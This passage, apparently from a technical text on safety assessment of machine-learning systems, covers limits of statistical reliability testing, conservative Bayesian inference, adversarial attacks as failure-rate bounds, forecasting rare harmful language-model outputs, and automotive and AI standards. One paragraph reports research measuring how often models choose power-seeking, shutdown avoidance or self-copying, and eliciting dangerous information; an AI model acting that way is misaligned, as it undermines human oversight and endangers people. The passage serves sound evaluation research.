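In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded from this kind of calculation that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. They found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix faults, also need too much testing.

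Butler and Finelli also argued that redundancy would not solve the problem. Suppose three networks each fail on one image in 1,000, and the system fails only if all three fail on the same image. If their failures are independent, the system fails once in a billion images. But if a tenth of the first network's failures are on images that also fool the other two, the system fails once in 10,000. Testing each network separately takes only a few thousand images, but it takes billions of images to show that all three fail together no more than once in a billion.

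Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion about ultra-high reliability in 1993. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the reliability levels that engineers can justify scientifically as "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing of software at its strictest safety level but accepts that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

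Multi-level splitting has this limit too. It can estimate a failure probability of one in a trillion around a given image, but it cannot add the rare scenes that are missing from the test set.

Retraining the network makes the problem worse because the failure-free hours come from the previous version. They may still be relevant to the new version, but anyone who relies on them has to argue why.

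### What prior evidence can add

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian inference combines that knowledge with the test results, but it normally needs a prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify a prior in that much detail. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only part of the prior and fills in the rest as pessimistically as possible. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed a version in 2011 for software that had shown no failures.

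Suppose an engineer has a confidence of $\theta$ that the failure probability is at most some tiny value $\varepsilon$, and wants to show that it is below a larger value $p$. The most pessimistic prior puts the failure probability at exactly $\varepsilon$ if the engineer is right, and barely above $p$ if the engineer is wrong. After $n$ tests without a failure, the confidence that the failure probability is below $p$ is then at least

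$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

For a limit of 0.1% and an $\varepsilon$ close to zero, an engineer who starts with 90% confidence reaches 95% after 747 tests without a failure. Starting from 50% takes 2,943 tests, almost the same as the 2,995 needed without a prior. For a limit of one in a billion, starting from 90% reduces the number of tests needed from three billion to about 750 million, which is still far too many to run.

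This result depends on the prior confidence being justified. If a prior confidence of 50% is more reasonable than 90%, the same 747 tests support only 68% confidence. If the prior belief was that the system never fails, a single failure disproves it, and the most pessimistic prior then leaves no confidence that the limit holds.

For conventional software, confidence in near-perfection might come from a simple design, a careful development process or a formal proof. Zhao and colleagues note that such prior knowledge is hard to obtain for neural networks. Confidence of 90% would be hard to defend for an image classifier that already makes mistakes on its test set. It would be more plausible for a small controller with a proof that covers nearly all of its operating conditions.

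### Adversarial failures as an upper limit

Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth (2023), in *Safety-critical computer vision*, propose attacking a few images to estimate an upper bound on how often a network fails in bad but ordinary conditions. They argue that dust, lens flare, rain or a faulty sensor may sometimes cause by accident what an attacker does on purpose. If nothing in ordinary use could be worse than an attack, the failure rate under attack should be at least as high as the rate in use. Engineers could check this bound after every software change.

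Meyers and colleagues tested a modified ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a simpler network on MNIST, with defences such as added noise, coarser pixel values and a cap on the network's confidence. They ran eight kinds of attack on each network, using the same 100 images and limiting each attack to ten iterations. The attacks included PGD, HopSkipJump and an adversarial patch, which is a small pattern that covers part of any picture. They repeated the tests with many settings for the attacks and defences, and used the spread of the results as a confidence interval.

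They measured the failure rate as

$$\frac{\text{wrong classifications}}{\text{processing time in seconds}}.$$

The failure rate under attack was roughly 0.1 per second for MNIST and 100 per second for CIFAR-10. No defence helped against every attack. Meyers and colleagues compared the results with a limit of $10^{-9}$ failures per second for life-threatening situations and concluded that every ResNet configuration they tested fell far short of safety-critical standards.

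The verdict is probably right, but the attacks do not establish it, because they give only an upper bound on the failure rate. The real rate could be below the permitted rate even when the bound is above it. The error rate on undisturbed images is better evidence. Meyers and colleagues put it at about $10^{-4}$ per second, or 100,000 times the limit. But this comparison treats every wrong label as life-threatening, and many do no harm.

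Measuring failures per unit of processing time also distorts the results. As Meyers and colleagues acknowledge, a faster processor raises the failure rate even though the network misclassifies the same images. A defence that only slows the network down lowers the rate. Much of the improvement they measured came from extra processing time rather than better accuracy. For a car, failures per camera image or per hour of driving would make more sense.

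### When the upper limit holds

Let $F$ be the failure rate in use, $W$ the worst-case accuracy and $A$ the accuracy under attack, all for images from the operational profile. If the perturbation set contains every disturbance that occurs, then

$$F \le 1-W.$$

The failure rate under attack, $1-A$, is an upper bound on $F$ only if the search finds a failing perturbation for nearly every image that has one, so that $A$ is close to $W$. Otherwise, $F$ could be higher or lower than $1-A$.

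The 49 whole-pixel shifts meet this condition, because an engineer can try them all. In the earlier test plan, 82.5% of images stayed correct under every shift. If the camera moves only in these ways, the failure rate is therefore at most 17.5%, apart from sampling error. The rate was 10% when all shifts were equally likely.

An adversarial test doesn't give a reliable upper bound on the failure rate in use if its search for errors is weak. PGD left 88% of images correctly classified on one of the networks that Boytsov and colleagues built to study gradient masking, which suggests an upper bound of 12%, but an adapted attack reduced the accuracy to zero. The bound is also unreliable if the attack covers the wrong disturbances, since a network trained to resist pixel changes may still fail when the image shifts.

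Meyers and colleagues accept that their attacks are not optimal and may underestimate failures, but argue that this only strengthens their conclusion. That is reasonable when the tests are used to reject a network, because a stronger attack could only find more failures. But the guarantee no longer holds when the tests are used to accept a network, because the attacks may have missed failures.

Even with a perfect attack, 100 images would be too few. If the attack found no failures, the 95% upper bound on the share of vulnerable images would still be about 3%, which is 30 million times one in a billion. The spread between attack settings does not include the uncertainty from testing so few images, because every setting used the same ones.

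Attacks are more useful for discarding fragile designs early. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Meyers (2025) repeats the earlier study's conclusion and describes a newer metric for this purpose that predicts how soon a network will fail under attack.

### Forecasting failures at a larger scale

Developers of language models may test a few thousand requests before release, while users send billions a day. Jones and colleagues' forecasting method is meant to predict failures in use from these smaller tests. It extrapolates from each test request's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour.

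Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one request in $n$ reaches or exceeds. The method assumes that, for large $n$,

$$-\ln Q(n) = c\,n^{-k},$$

and estimates the constants $c$ and $k$ from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-8}$ and the worst in 1,000 has one of $10^{-6}$. A tenfold increase in requests has multiplied the exponent by 0.75. If the pattern continues, the worst request in 10,000 will have a probability of $10^{-4.5}$, or about one in 32,000, and the worst in 100,000 will reach one in 2,400.

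When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the tests on requests for dangerous information. They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer among $n$ requests,

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the elicitation probability of request $i$. This can be high even if no single request is dangerous. With a million requests that each have a one-in-a-million chance, it is 63%. From samples of 1,000 requests, the forecasts of this risk were typically wrong by a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for a curve fitted to all the requests.

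Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, because that needs only one run of the model. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted when the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

The researchers also tried the method on a model's answers to multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Each of 100,000 system prompts gave the model a different job or personality. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the curve fitted to all the data. The researchers caution that answers to invented multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

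The forecasts cover larger numbers of the same kind of request as in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the kind of request changes, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model's answers. Their largest simulated deployments were at most a few thousand times the size of the test, far short of the billions of requests a popular model receives. They suggest drawing the test requests from past use or a small trial release, and updating the forecasts as new requests arrive.

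### What standards require

None of the main standards and laws converts a robustness score into a permitted failure rate. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, recommends fault injection to check that safety mechanisms work, most strongly for functions with the highest risk ratings. Its numerical limits on failure rates apply to random hardware faults. The standard was not written for a network that misreads a shifted sign while the electronics work correctly.

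ISO 21448 covers hazards of that kind, which come from a system's limitations rather than a broken part. Its preliminary version concentrated on driver assistance, as Burton and colleagues observed in 2019, but the full 2022 standard also covers fully automated driving. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adapts the approach of both standards to AI in road vehicles. Under it, manufacturers should support their safety claims with a structured argument and evidence.

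The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods, Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods, and Part 3 covers statistical methods. These documents can help engineers choose a test and describe it properly, but the tolerable failure rate depends on the application.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Where appropriate, they must also have protection against adversarial examples. The article sets no numerical threshold, and it does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own EU safety legislation.

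### How a test enters a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Burton and colleagues express the role of a test in it roughly as follows:

$$E(s) > T \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr(G \mid A) > c.$$

Here $E(s)$ is the result on a sample $s$, $T$ is the target for the test, $A$ is the set of assumptions about the operating conditions, $G$ is the safety guarantee, and $c$ is the performance the system needs. The test can show that $E(s)$ is above $T$, but the rest of the safety case has to justify the step marked by the arrow.

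Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that a sign reader is right at least 80% of the time when the camera mount moves. Testing all 49 shifts on 10,000 images gives a worst-case accuracy of 82.5%, with a sampling error of less than one percentage point. This result supports the claim only if the mount never moves by more than three pixels, fractional shifts are no harder than whole-pixel ones, and the test images resemble those on the road. If an ageing mount loosens and starts to move by five pixels, the result is still accurate for the shifts tested but no longer supports the claim.

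Burton and colleagues assessed two kinds of evidence, an ordinary test set and a method that searches exhaustively for failures in small regions around chosen images:

| Point to justify | Ordinary test set | Search around chosen images |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence reveals relevant faults | It can miss systematic weaknesses and is poor at finding robustness failures | It covers only the perturbations that the engineer has defined |
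| The measurement matters for safety | Failures occur on realistic images, but the equipment may differ in use | The link to performance in use is unclear |
| The sample is representative | It may share the training set's biases and lack rare situations | The result depends heavily on the starting images |
| The result extends to other inputs | The size and variety of the set limit the claim | There is no clear method for extending it |

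Burton and colleagues illustrated the first point with a pedestrian detector. A test set may include people who are partly hidden behind street furniture, but counting the missed pedestrians is not enough to tell which body parts the network relies on. They therefore looked for groups of nodes that respond to the lower half of the body, and then masked that half in 383 test images. One group was active for 85% of the visible pedestrians but only 5% of the masked ones.

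This is evidence that part of the network depends on people's legs being visible. It does not show how often the detector misses a person whose legs are hidden, because other nodes may recognise the head and shoulders. An engineer could measure this by comparing detection rates with and without the mask, and then add more images of people behind pushchairs and parked cars to the test set.
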